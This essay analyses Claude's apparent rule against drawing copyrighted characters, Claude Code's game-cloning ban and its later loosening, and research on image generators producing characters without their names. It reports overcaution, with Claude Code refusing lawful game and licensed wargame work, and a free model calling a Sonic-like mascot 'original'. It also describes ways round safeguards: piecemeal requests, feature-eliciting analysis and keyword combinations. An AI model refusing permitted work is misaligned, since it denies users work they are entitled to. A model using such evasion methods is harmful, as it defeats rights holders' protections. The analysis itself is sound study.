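Anthropic is more lenient about writing. The same prompt lets Claude write stories about fictional characters, so the parent could have a story in which Sonic comes to the party, but no picture of it. An unlicensed story can also infringe the copyright in a character, and Anthropic doesn't explain why it treats stories and pictures differently. One possible reason is that any recognizable drawing of Sonic copies his artists' design, while a story can use his name and hardly mention his looks.

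### Judging the finished picture

Claude judges a request by "what the finished picture would add up to". If the details clearly identify a known character, Claude treats the request as if it had named the character.

Copyright law is a good reason for this approach. A court would compare a drawing of Sonic with the original and reach the same view whatever words the user had typed. A filter for names would also block too much, since the word "sonic" appears in requests about sonic booms and ultrasound scanners.

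Some users also request a character in pieces. One might ask for a blue ball with eyes, then add quills, a tan muzzle, white gloves and finally red shoes. No single message includes a request for Sonic, so a filter that checked each one separately would pass them all. A model that checks how the whole drawing will look after each change should stop, probably around the muzzle or the gloves.

The rule is hard to apply because Claude has to decide before the picture exists. It must predict the picture from a description, even though the outcome is largely its own choice. The prompt "a blue hedgehog running really fast" doesn't require Claude to draw Sonic. Claude could draw a small, round, four-legged hedgehog with a blue tint that resembles no existing character, and the rule, read literally, allows that picture.

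In Anthropic's own example, though, Claude declines because the parent evidently means Sonic, before anyone knows how the drawing would turn out. So Claude has to consider what the user has in mind as well as what the picture would look like. Usually these lead to the same answer, since a user who wants Sonic will keep asking for changes until the picture resembles him. They lead to different answers for a parent whose child simply likes blue hedgehogs, and Claude would wrongly turn that parent away.

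### Why changing one detail is not enough

Some invented numbers show how a few ordinary details can identify a character. Suppose that for every 1,000 cartoon requests that do not mean Sonic, one does. The odds that a cartoon request means him are then 1:1,000. Each detail in the request changes the odds according to how much more often it appears in requests that mean Sonic than in requests that do not:

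$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{Sonic})}{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{not Sonic})}$$

Suppose a blue hedgehog is 2,000 times as common in requests from users who want Sonic as in other requests, great speed is 10 times as common, and red shoes are 20 times as common.

| Detail in the request | Multiply by | Odds that it means Sonic | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
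| A cartoon | | 1:1,000 | 0.1% |
| A blue hedgehog | 2,000 | 2:1 | 67% |
| Running very fast | 10 | 20:1 | 95% |
| In red shoes | 20 | 400:1 | 99.8% |

If the user leaves out the shoes, the odds are still 20:1. The parent in Anthropic's example never mentions shoes, so the odds for the birthday banner are 20:1 even before Claude considers the remark that the boy "loves that little guy".

Changing the colour does not help much either. Suppose that a green hedgehog multiplies the odds by only 100, since most people who want Sonic ask for blue. The odds for a fast green hedgehog in red shoes are then also 20:1. The user would have to change the colour and drop the shoes to bring the odds down to even.

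Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the details are independent within each group of requests, and they probably aren't. People who want some other fast animal may well put it in running shoes, so the shoes should count for less once the request has mentioned speed. If the shoes multiplied the odds by 5 instead of 20, the total would still be high, at 100:1.

The odds also measure only whom the user means, not whether a picture infringes copyright. Viewers of *The Greatest American Hero* could think of Superman without the show having copied him. At any odds, some refusals would be mistakes. At 20:1, about one user in 21 had some other hedgehog in mind, or nearly 48,000 in a million such requests. If Claude declined every request for a blue hedgehog, at 2:1, a third of the refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic's word "clearly" suggests that it wants Claude to be fairly sure, but Anthropic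 gives no threshold.

### What Claude offers instead

After declining, Claude may not swap in a few "alternative" elements that still combine into the same recognizable image. Whatever it delivers must have none of the work's signature features, the traits that together make a character or work recognizable, and no real names, titles, credits or brand names.

This standard is stricter than the one for a first request. Someone who starts by asking for a hedgehog in red trainers will probably get one, because those details alone do not clearly identify Sonic. If the same person first asks for Sonic and Claude declines, the hedgehog in red trainers is no longer a suitable substitute, since red shoes are among Sonic's signature features. That seems reasonable, because once a user has asked for Sonic by name, the odds no longer start at 1:1,000 and the user is likely to see any near match as Sonic.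 Under the lyrics rule, Claude also keeps declining reworded versions of a request for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic introduces the drawing rule with "The same applies", so Claude presumably does this for drawings too.

In the hedgehog example, Claude declines in one sentence and draws a skateboarding axolotl with a comet's tail. The axolotl keeps the speed and the party mood, which nobody owns, but not the species, the colour or anything else about Sonic. In its note on the example, Anthropic praises the axolotl as an unrelated design "rather than a disguised variant". The boy may still be disappointed, since he loves Sonic and might not know what an axolotl is.

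The second example concerns a specific work that also contains a character. A user asks for the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, Eric Carle's picture book, as an SVG that matches the original as closely as possible. Claude replies that the cover art is Carle's and that the caterpillar is itself a protected character, so repainting or rearranging the cover would not help. It then offers two alternatives:

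1. an original picture-book cover with bold, hand-painted colours and simple shapes, for which Claude would invent both the creature and the title;
2. a discussion in words of the original's composition, palette and typography, in case the user is studying the design.

The first offer comes close to Carle's style, which anyone may imitate. A snail in bright painted colours would be fine, but a green caterpillar with a red face would reproduce the character. Anthropic adds that if the user accepts, the new SVG must contain none of the character's signature elements.

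### Two informal tests

The day after the date on the prompt, Willison sent Claude the hedgehog request and got almost the same reply as in the example, including the comet-tailed axolotl. The main difference was that the axolotl was "blazing" rather than "grinding" across the letters. Willison thought the drawing was not very good. Claude also offered to add the boy's name or age, or to change the colours to suit the party.

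This shows only that Claude can follow an example it has just been given. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that examples "tend to constrain" the newer models because the models are more imaginative than the examples. The repeated axolotl is consistent with this. A more informative test would be to describe a character that the prompt does not mention, such as a moustached plumber in a red cap, and check whether Claude recognizes him and comes up with its own replacement.

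In an online discussion of Willison's post, a commenter reported trying the request for a fast blue hedgehog on the free version of Claude. It declined to draw Sonic because he is copyrighted, then offered to design an original, speedy blue hedgehog mascot with the same energy. That description matches the original request, so on the invented odds it still points to Sonic at 20:1. The mascot is a disguised variant, at least as Claude described it. Whether the drawing infringed would depend on its face, quills and other details.

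The free version was probably running a different model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, only paying users can use that later model, and the same was probably true of Fable 5.1. The free model recognized the character and correctly refused, then undid the refusal in its next sentence. It also called the mascot original, although it had kept every detail that identified Sonic.

Each test was a single attempt. Another commenter pointed out that the hedgehog request is a poor benchmark, because a weaker model may miss the hint and draw an ordinary hedgehog on four legs. That model would appear to break the rule when it had only failed to recognize Sonic.

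### Silence about signature features

When Claude declines, it names the work or character only once. It does not describe how the original looks or list the features it is leaving out. It also refuses to help a user bring a drawing closer to the original, even when the user asks it to critique its own work.

Suppose Claude has drawn a cartoon hedgehog and the user asks what is missing. If Claude answers that the hedgehog needs white gloves and eyes that join in the middle, the user can ask for those two changes next. After a few rounds, Claude would have designed Sonic even though it never agreed to draw him.

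Anthropic gives no reason in the drawing rule for the silence about characters. Elsewhere in the prompt, in a much more serious passage on child safety, it tells Claude not to explain which cues led to a refusal because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". The same reason probably applies to the drawing rule.

If a picture includes a known character or a real name despite the rule, another clause forbids Claude to describe it as original. This matters most to users who plan to sell the picture, because a false assurance could persuade them to print a thousand T-shirts.

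### What remains allowed

Claude may draw its own inventions and generic subjects. Anthropic's examples of generic subjects are a bat, a prism splitting light and a phone screen with made-up apps. Anthropic seems to have chosen them because each resembles something famous: Batman's emblem, the cover of Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* and the icons on an iPhone. Claude should therefore be able to draw an ordinary prism for a physics worksheet, even though the album cover also shows one.

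Claude may also draw public-domain works, but not a studio's modern redesign of one. For example, Claude can draw the 1928 Mickey Mouse but should leave out the pupils added to his eyes in later versions. This rule matches the Sherlock Holmes decision.

Anthropic sets no cutoff date for pictures. For lyrics and poems, it allows only those first published before 1929, a cutoff already two years behind US law. If Claude applied that cutoff to drawings, it would wrongly refuse to draw Mickey Mouse in the white gloves he first wore in 1929.

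Users may have Claude work on their own artwork or logos. Claude can easily do this for a bakery whose logo it has never encountered, but it can't check who is asking. Under the lyrics rule, it declines lines that a person pastes in and claims as their own song. It would presumably be just as sceptical of someone who claimed to own a famous sportswear logo. Anthropic makes no provision for licences, so a company licensed by Sega to make Sonic party banners would get the same refusal as the parent.

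Claude may also describe or analyse a protected picture in words, which is in tension with its not revealing signature features. A user can ask for a careful analysis of Sonic's design and later put the details into a request for a picture. Claude should still decline that request because the details together describe Sonic, but the user will already have learned most of what Claude was supposed to withhold.

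### Objections to the rule

The rule works only if Claude recognizes the character, so it mostly protects famous ones. An illustrator with a few hundred readers owns her cartoon hedgehog as fully as Sega owns Sonic, but Claude may not recognize hers. It may also not recognize a character that first appeared after its training ended.

Anthropic could reply that a model is unlikely to copy a character it has never encountered. If Claude draws something like the illustrator's hedgehog from a short description, that looks more like independent creation than copying. Famous characters are also the ones that users request most and that a model learns best. This is a good answer for short descriptions, but not for a user who uploads the illustrator's drawing, or describes it line by line, and asks for the same figure in a new pose. Claude would then be copying a character without recognizing it,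 and the rule wouldn't stop it.

The rule also makes no exception for parody or fan art. Under Anthropic's wording, Claude may not draw a known character "at all". This applies even though a cartoonist who draws Sonic to mock Sega's business decisions may have a fair use defence, and a fan who draws him for a bedroom wall does little obvious harm.

One defence of this rule is that Claude can't verify why someone wants a picture or where it will end up, and fair use depends on both. A user could label any request a parody, and even real parodists have lost in court, as the Air Pirates cartoonists did against Disney. Claude can still discuss the joke, write a satirical story or draw a parody with invented characters. These reasons justify caution, but they support a total ban less strongly. Some requests make their purpose plain, such as one for a newspaper-style cartoon in which Sonic waits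 at a bus stop because Sega has cancelled his next game. An exception for requests that are clearly parodies would let some bad ones through, but Anthropic could limit it to cases where the joke depends on the character. Claude Code's ban on copying games raises the more general problem of refusing too much.

Claude's silence about features creates a problem for people who want to stay within the law. Someone designing a hedgehog mascot for a running club might ask Claude how to keep it from resembling Sonic. A human designer or lawyer would answer that question. Claude can hardly answer it without describing the features that make Sonic recognizable, which it is not supposed to do if it has already declined to draw him.

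Anthropic's best reply is that the same list would help someone trying to get as close to Sonic as possible, and Claude can't tell the two people apart. The club's designer could also ask for an analysis of Sonic in words, which the rule allows. But anyone can see what Sonic looks like with an image search, so withholding the list protects very little. Refusing to critique and redraw a picture until it matches the original seems more useful, because Claude would then be doing the copying. Anthropic could let Claude share the list and keep that refusal without losing much. It has already published the rule, so users can read in general terms where the boundary lies, even if Claude won't discuss it.

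### Other models and safeguards

Anthropic has not explained why it added the rule in September. Willison doubted that the timing of the ban on lyrics was a coincidence, since news had broken a few days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics. His inference doesn't cover the drawing rule, which may have been added along with the lyrics ban or prompted by the improvement he also noticed in Claude's SVG drawings. A commenter discussing his post suggested that Anthropic wrote part of the prompt more for the opposing lawyers than for Claude. That is speculation, but a published rule would be easier to show to a judge than a tendency the model learned in training.

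The rule is unusually long for this model. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut its web search instructions from a detailed scale, with numbers of searches for each kind of question, to a single sentence about using as many as needed. Breunig interprets another new line, which tells Claude to avoid the word "honestly", as a quick fix for a habit that Anthropic had not managed to train away in time. The drawing rule could be a similar fix, in which case it would make sense for Anthropic to spell out every loophole for now and shorten the rule once it had trained Claude to behave as intended.

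As a separate safeguard, Anthropic may also send Claude a message called "ip_reminder" during a conversation, with "ip" presumably short for intellectual property. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) already lists it in the April prompt for the earlier model Opus 4.7. Anthropic sends such reminders when a user's message triggers a classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories, or when some other condition is met. The prompts don't include the ip_reminder's wording or its specific trigger.

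Anthropic promises that its reminders will never loosen Claude's restrictions, so the ip_reminder can make Claude more careful about a drawing but can't be used to permit one. If a user's message ends with an official-looking note that Sega has approved a banner, Claude should be suspicious of it.

The reminder is much more widespread than the drawing rule. It appears without the drawing rule in the June prompt for Fable 5.1's predecessor, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), and in three versions of the prompt for Opus 5, a model one tier below Fable, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

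| Model | Date of prompt | Drawing rule | ip_reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | No | Yes |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | No | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 30 October 2026 | No | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 9 November 2026 | No | Yes |

In the Opus 5 prompts, Anthropic even tells Claude to decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", which a hedgehog on a birthday banner is very unlikely to do. Users can also switch models mid-conversation, so someone whom Fable 5.1 had refused could repeat the request to Opus 5. That might not work, because Opus 5 may have learned in training to avoid known characters, and the ip_reminder may also lead it to refuse.

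Anthropic doesn't publish all of its instructions either. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool missing from its published prompt and got the reply that Anthropic adds further blocks of text for particular features, including file creation. Those blocks could contain more instructions about drawing.

The published rule is part of Claude's system prompts, which, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, apply to the Claude website and mobile apps but not to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A firm that used the API to run a birthday-banner service would have to write its own refusal rule or rely on whatever Claude had learned in training.

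Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. It remains unconfirmed whether the prompts for either model keep the drawing rule.

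## Claude Code's ban on copying games, and the cost of refusing too much

In late October 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a rule against copying video games when working in Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running software. About a week later, Anthropic loosened the rule because Claude had been refusing projects that copied nothing. A model can also wrongly refuse requests for pictures that copy nothing.

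### Two sentences and a week of complaints

Games had suddenly become easy to make. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) described four browser games he had made in a few weeks without looking at the code. He made one of them, a spot-the-difference puzzle about trees, with a single prompt.

Other people were using AI on games they didn't own. Bhutia, in *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games*, describes a free game that merged two commercial ones so that Spider-Man could swing through Batman's Gotham, and says that many hobbyists making games like this used Claude. Small studios worried about their unreleased work. Some cancelled public demos because they feared others would reverse-engineer them, according to Kicevski (2026) in *Anthropic Adds a Claude Code Rule Against Recreating Existing Games*. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's Claude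 AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* that scammers also threatened to turn developers' demos into finished games before the originals came out.

Around 27 October, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) quotes them from Chasm, a YouTuber who spotted the change. Under these instructions, Claude was to go ahead with original games, genre games and anything based on the user's own designs, but it could not recreate a specific existing game, "even if it is renamed or called original". Anthropic sent the sentences from its own servers, and users had no setting to turn them off.

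Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the change on 30 October in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026). He said that using Claude to infringe other people's rights breaks Anthropic's usage policy, but that original games and genre games were "meant to keep working". He invited people to send him cases where Claude had refused to help with their own work.

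Developers were already complaining about the ban. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, describes the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Claude Code had begun refusing this work, and Anthropic's support bot said the policy had no exceptions. The developer objected that a blanket rule "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work" and asked for a way to verify professionals.

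In early November Osmani announced a correction in version 2.1.317. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* quotes him as saying that Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Claude Code修改游戏开发限制* (2026), says that Osmani admitted the rule had been too broad and that users may now name an existing game to explain the mechanics they want. If they plainly ask for a copy, Claude still declines and suggests an original game with a similar experience.

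### What the model got wrong

A user who types "make Candy Crush" is naming the thing to copy, but a name can also be shorthand for mechanics. Takahashi (2026), in *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude*, gives the example of a "match-3 game like Candy Crush". In such a game, the player swaps neighbouring pieces to line up three of a kind, which disappear and let the pieces above them fall. Willison (2026) used a name in the same way when he called his game Battle Drones a "Command & Conquer style" strategy game. Anyone who has played Command & Conquer knows roughly what to expect from that description.

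US copyright doesn't protect the rules of a game, but it does protect the artwork, music and text, and sometimes the overall look. In 2012 a federal court in New Jersey ruled against Xio, a company that had studied the law and tried to take only the rules of Tetris for its game Mino. Xio had also copied the look of the falling pieces and the dimensions of the playing field. Anthropic was therefore right that giving a copy a new name doesn't make it acceptable. But a developer who wants only the mechanics of Candy Crush is asking for something anyone may use.

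Claude often treated the shorthand as a request for a copy, and the wording of the rule probably encouraged this. The rule allowed games in a genre and barred copies of a specific game, but gave no guidance on requests that mentioned both. Developers who explained that their project was original and only inspired by Candy Crush may have made Claude more suspicious, because Anthropic had warned it that people would call their copies original.

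Taken literally, the second sentence also bars chess, which is a specific existing game. A human programmer would see that Anthropic didn't mean chess, and Claude may have too. But when a rule leaves readers to infer such exceptions, they will sometimes fail to.

In the wargame maker's case, Claude had not misread the request, because a digital version of a particular board game is a recreation. The work was lawful if the clients held the rights to the games. If they had only bought boxed copies, they could use the rules but had no general right to adapt the map and artwork. One commenter on the complaint argued that the work was no different from any other unauthorised port unless it was for the rights holders. The November correction helps people who cite a game as a reference, but none of the reported changes help someone who has permission to recreate one.

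Claude kept working on the wargame projects after the rule had reportedly arrived, and stopped only when the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected them. It then refused in new sessions on the same code. Another commenter suggested that the project's saved memory or version history now contained the refusal, which would mean that Claude was relying on its earlier decision. This is one developer's account, but it suggests that users who ask whether their work is allowed may be more likely to be refused than users who don't ask.

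### Characters as subjects and as references

People name characters for different reasons. Someone who asks for Sonic on a birthday cake wants a picture of Sonic. A running club might ask for a tortoise mascot with as much swagger as Sonic, which is a trait Sega doesn't own. An illustrator might name a character in order to avoid it, by asking for a cartoon mouse that nobody could mistake for Mickey. A filter that reacts to names would block all three requests, although only the first requires drawing a protected design.

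Claude should handle the tortoise correctly, because its rule against drawing known characters is based on the finished picture. It could still make a mistake if it took the mention of Sonic as evidence of what the user secretly wanted, much as it seems to have done with Candy Crush.

Referring to a character is riskier than referring to a game, however. "Like Candy Crush" conveys a lot about mechanics, which are free to use, whereas much of what "like Sonic" conveys is his appearance, which Sega owns. If a user asks for "a hedgehog like Sonic", little remains of the request once the quills, gloves and shoes are removed. This may be why Anthropic's substitute for a copied game is a similar game, while its substitute for the parent who wanted Sonic is a much less similar character, a skateboarding axolotl.

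When it is unclear why a user has named a character, the assistant can ask what they like about it. A user who likes Sonic's speed can have a fast tortoise or a fast hedgehog of a new design, while one who likes his face wants Sonic himself. Asking adds one message, a small inconvenience compared with refusing a lawful request, but users would soon tire of being asked every time.

### Deciding when to refuse

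No refusal rule can avoid both kinds of mistake, so a company has to decide which to risk. Let $p$ be the probability that a request would lead to an infringing copy, $C_{\text{copy}}$ the harm if the system makes that copy, and $C_{\text{refusal}}$ the harm if it refuses a lawful request. Refusing does less expected harm when

$$p\,C_{\text{copy}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{refusal}}, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_{\text{refusal}}}{C_{\text{copy}}}$$

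Suppose an infringing copy does four times as much harm as a needless refusal. The system should then refuse when the probability of infringement exceeds 20% (odds of 1:4). But a company that counts only a tenth of the user's loss from a needless refusal will refuse above about 2% (odds of 1:40).

Companies have good reason to give the user's loss less weight. A copyright owner can sue for heavy damages, while a user whose request is refused can do little except complain or switch to a competitor. Complaints sometimes work. Claude Code's users write software for a living, know where to report a fault and can pay a competitor instead, and Anthropic changed the game rule within days. A parent who can't get a hedgehog for a party banner will probably just give up, so companies are less likely to hear about image requests they wrongly refuse.

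It is hard to say how common those mistakes are. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o don't separate copyright from its other content policies, and the evidence on the game rule is mostly individual complaints, some of which don't concern copying. Constantin notes that Claude Code's separate safeguards against hacking had also flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game. To measure the mistakes properly for characters, a test would need pairs of requests that name the same character, once as the subject and once as a reference, and licensed and public-domain uses that the system should allow.

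### What users lose

The copyright statute lists criticism, comment and teaching among the purposes for which a use may be fair. A lecturer on animation who wants to show how Mickey Mouse's eyes changed between 1928 and 1939 needs pictures of both versions. An unrelated mouse or the 1928 version alone wouldn't show the change. The lecturer can find stills from the films, and often should. A refusal does more harm when the lecturer needs a picture that doesn't exist yet, such as a diagram that breaks a character's face into circles and ovals.

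Fan art has a weaker legal position. A fan who draws Sonic in a new scene is usually making an adaptation without permission, and loving the character is not a legal defence. Yet many owners tolerate fan art, and some benefit from doing so. Sega had developers from the Sonic fan-game community make *Sonic Mania*, an official game released in 2017. An AI system that refuses all fan art takes the choice of what to tolerate away from the owner. But owners came to accept work by fans who had taken the time to learn to draw, and they may feel differently about software that produces a finished Sonic in seconds.

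Hobbyists who keep old games playable raise a similar question. Bhutia cites an estimate that about 87% of games launched before 2010 are "critically endangered" as the machines that ran them disappear. Public-domain exceptions barely help these hobbyists because video games are too young. Even a game published in 1972 can stay under US copyright until the end of 2067. The exceptions are more useful to people who want to draw old cartoon characters, such as the first Mickey Mouse.

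Licensed users have the strongest complaint about refusals, because the rights owner has agreed to what they are doing. Refusing a bakery that is licensed to put Sonic on its cakes protects nobody and only sends the bakery to another tool, or to an illustrator who can check the license.

### Why companies refuse anyway

It is hard for a model to verify a licence. The bakery could upload its contract, but anyone with a word processor and a copy of Sega's logo could forge one. Even a genuine licence may cover cakes but not posters, or one country but not another. US law lets people record copyright transfers and licences with the Copyright Office, but most ordinary merchandise deals never appear there. A company could instead verify accounts, as the wargame maker proposed, by having staff check documents once and then unlock particular characters. That might be worth the cost for a toy manufacturer,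 but hardly for one banner.

Owners could do some of the checking by giving AI companies a list of approved licensees. Large studios have the staff for this, but an illustrator with three small licences probably does not. A list also wouldn't help parodists and teachers, who rely on fair use and need no licence.

Owners have a better argument for caution when they point to the number of copies AI could make possible. Reverse-engineering a game used to take a small group of enthusiasts years, and an owner could ignore a project that few people would ever finish. Kicevski reports that the latest Steam Next Fest, an online showcase of game demos, had twice as many demos as the one before, and that games made with AI help accounted for most of the increase. Many of those games are surely original, but if even a small share are copies, the owners of the copied games now have far more to find and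 challenge. Courts judging fair use also ask what would happen to the market if many people did what the defendant did, so a copy can be harmless on its own and still not qualify as fair use.

Companies also worry about their own liability. The *Cox* decision won't help them if a court decides that they made the copy themselves. Claude Code writes the program and often runs it, so the company behind it can't easily claim to be only a supplier of tools. The same is true when an assistant itself draws a character, such as a hedgehog, in full detail.

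An online shop could enforce the law later, when it can see the finished game or T-shirt, its price, its seller and any complaint from the rights owner. But shops have reasons to stay out of it. Tom Giardino of Valve, which runs Steam, told developers that the company did not want to decide which tools they could use, and offered no specific remedy for clones. An AI's refusal to make an image also prevents copies that would never reach a shop. I think shops are better placed to judge commercial use, provided they act on complaints, and that AI companies could then be less strict about pictures for private use. They would still have little control over where those pictures ended up.

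### Why parody is hard to judge in advance

Parody is the hardest case for a refusal rule. A parody fails if nobody recognizes its target, so a parodist needs the same features that make a disguised variant suspicious.

US courts have also found it hard to decide how much a parody may copy. In *Walt Disney Productions v. Air Pirates*, the Ninth Circuit objected to how much the cartoonists had copied, not to their mocking Disney. The cartoonists argued that the joke worked best if readers at first mistook the drawings for the real thing. The court replied that a parodist may take what is needed to bring the original to mind, but not everything that would make the best parody. Readers recognize Mickey Mouse from very little, and the comics mocked his wholesome personality more than his looks, so the cartoonists did not need to copy his looks so closely.

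The Supreme Court was more generous in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The publisher of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" refused to let the rap group 2 Live Crew parody it, but the group sold its version anyway. The parody kept the famous opening line and bass riff but replaced Orbison's romantic longing with crude jokes about hairy, bald and unfaithful women. The trial court ruled for the group, but the appeals court reversed, partly because the record was commercial.

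The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. It held that a commercial parody can be fair use, and that a parodist may take even the heart of a work, since that is what the audience will recognize. The publisher's refusal of permission did not count against the group. Lost sales of the original would matter only if people bought the parody as a substitute, not if its mockery put them off the original. The Court left the song's legality undecided and sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether the group had repeated the riff too often, and whether the song harmed the market for an ordinary rap version. The parties later settled.

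Three courts heard the same finished song, read full legal arguments about it, and still disagreed. An AI system has to decide from a sentence or two, before there is a picture to check for how much it copies. The amount copied was the decisive point against the Air Pirates.

The Supreme Court also distinguished parody from satire. Parody comments at least partly on the work it borrows from, while satire uses the work to mock something else and so needs a better reason to borrow it. A cartoon of Sonic stuck at a bus stop could be either. If the joke is that a hero known for his speed has to wait for a bus, it comments on Sonic. If the cartoonist is complaining about the local bus service, almost any impatient character would do. Users may not know which they mean, and once they learn that the answer matters, they can easily claim parody.

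*Air Pirates* suggests a course between refusing a parody and copying the character perfectly. An assistant could draw a loose caricature, with a few drooping quills and a sulky smirk, that readers would recognize but nobody would buy in place of official Sonic merchandise. Anthropic's present drawing rule forbids even this caricature. If Anthropic allowed it, Claude would have to stop when the user asked it to remove the bus stop and tidy up the quills.

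## An experiment on character filters: why blocking names is not enough

Before an AI system can judge whether a use of a protected character is acceptable, it has to recognize that the request will produce one. The simplest check is a filter that looks for the character's name. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the name is missing. Image generators still drew many famous characters. None of the safeguards the researchers tried stopped this completely, although combining two of them came close.

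### Fifty characters and two measures

The researchers chose 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Sonic. They tested five image generators (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and OpenAI's DALL·E 3) and one video generator, VideoFusion. Anyone can download all of these models except DALL·E 3, so the researchers could see how the others behave without safeguards. Most of the detailed results come from Playground v2.5, which made the best pictures.

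Their first measure, DETECT, is the number of characters, out of 50, that are recognizable in the pictures. Because people could not label every picture, the researchers asked GPT-4V, a model that accepts images and text, whether each picture contained a copyrighted character and, if so, which one.

To check GPT-4V, six of the researchers independently labelled 200 pictures and took the majority view as correct. GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 82.5% of them. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected from chance, $p_e$:

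$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.648, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the pictures. The researchers usually agreed with one another slightly more than with GPT-4V. On pictures of 50 other characters, GPT-4V's accuracy was 80%. On the original set, its accuracy was much lower, at 69%, when the question named the character to look for, perhaps because the name biased its answers toward that character.

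DETECT measures recognition, which is not the same as infringement, as Ralph Hinkley's resemblance to Superman showed. He et al. accept this and treat recognition as a sign that a court would be more likely to find infringement.

The second measure, CONS, shows whether the picture still fits the request. Without it, a system could score perfectly on DETECT by returning a grey square every time. For each character $C$, the researchers wrote down a general description $s(C)$, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. Another model then estimated the probability that the picture $I_C$ showed it, and CONS is the average over all 50 characters:

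$$\text{CONS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{C} P(\text{yes} \mid I_C,\ \text{"Does this figure show } s(C)\text{?"})$$

A score of about 0.75 means a good fit, since Playground scored that when the prompt was just the character's name. When the researchers replaced three letters of each name at random, most of the pictures showed something else and the score was about 0.33, so a score near that means a poor fit.

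### How ordinary words lead to a character

When the prompt contained the name, Playground drew about 30 of the 50 characters recognizably. With one wrong letter in the name it drew eight, and with three wrong letters only one. But a list of blocked names would not be enough, because the same model also drew many characters from words that did not include the name.

| What the prompt contained | Characters recognized, out of 50 |
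|---|---|
| The character's name | 30.3 |
| The name with one letter replaced | 8 |
| The name with three letters replaced | 1 |
| A 60-word description without the name | 21.0 |
| Five words that often share a caption with the name | 19.7 |
| Twenty keywords | 28.0 |
| Fifty keywords | 29.7 |

He and colleagues call this indirect anchoring, where generic words make a model draw a known character even though the prompt doesn't name it. To find such words, they had GPT-4 suggest 50 for each character. They then ranked the suggestions in two main ways.

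One ranking used the image generator's own text encoder. If $g(C)$ is the encoder's list of numbers for the character's name and $g(w)$ the list for a candidate word, their closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{closeness}(C,w) = \frac{g(C)\cdot g(w)}{\lVert g(C)\rVert\,\lVert g(w)\rVert}$$

A word that scores near 1 points the generator in almost the same direction as the name. The researchers also ranked 100 whole descriptions of each character this way. The descriptions closest to the names produced 24 characters, while the most distant produced 16.

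The other ranking counted how often each word appeared with the name in a large collection of text. The researchers tried three collections of ordinary text and one of picture captions, LAION. The captions worked best, probably because image generators learn from captioned pictures. Five words chosen this way did nearly as well as a 60-word description, and twenty did better.

Two words were enough to produce Mario, one for video games and one for his job as a plumber. Most pictures that match only one of these words have nothing to do with him, but few subjects match both, and Mario probably accounts for most of the training pictures that do. If $a$ and $b$ are the two words, $P(\text{Mario} \mid a)$ and $P(\text{Mario} \mid b)$ can both be tiny while $P(\text{Mario} \mid a, b)$ is close to 1. A filter that checks words one at a time would not catch the combination, and blocking both words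 would also block unrelated requests about plumbers or video games.

It also means users can get a protected character by accident. Somebody who has never heard of Mario might type those two words, get an image of him and print it on a flyer.

DALL·E 3 had more protection than the other models. It refused prompts that named characters and rewrote the rest before drawing. Some descriptions of 60 words still led it to draw close likenesses. The researchers showed examples but did not report how often this happened.

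### The Snoopy problem

Image generators readily reproduce characters, even though they don't usually reproduce individual pictures from their training data. Sag (2023), in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI*, named this the Snoopy problem, after the dog in the comic strip *Peanuts*. The more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it.

Sag, a law professor at Emory University, tried to make Stable Diffusion reproduce a photograph of orange macarons from its training data by giving it the photograph's caption. The resulting images showed macarons but did not match the photograph. Stable Diffusion and another image generator, Midjourney, also failed to reproduce a Salvador Dalí painting from a description. But when Sag asked both for Snoopy on his doghouse, they drew a Snoopy that was probably close enough to infringe, although no picture exactly matched an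 existing one.

The difference arises because a model lowers its error during training by learning whatever the caption reliably predicts about the picture. The model learns little from a caption that appears with one photograph of macarons, because it sees that pairing rarely among millions of others. The name "Snoopy" appears with thousands of pictures in which the background, the pose and the other characters vary, but the black ears, round nose and white body stay the same. The model therefore links the name strongly to those features and much more weakly to any particular scene.

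Sag points out that the features a model learns are the kind of consistent, distinctive traits that the court looked for in the Batmobile case. A model learns them because pictures of the character share them. Drawing a character more consistently therefore strengthens the studio's claim to it and also makes an image generator learn it more firmly.

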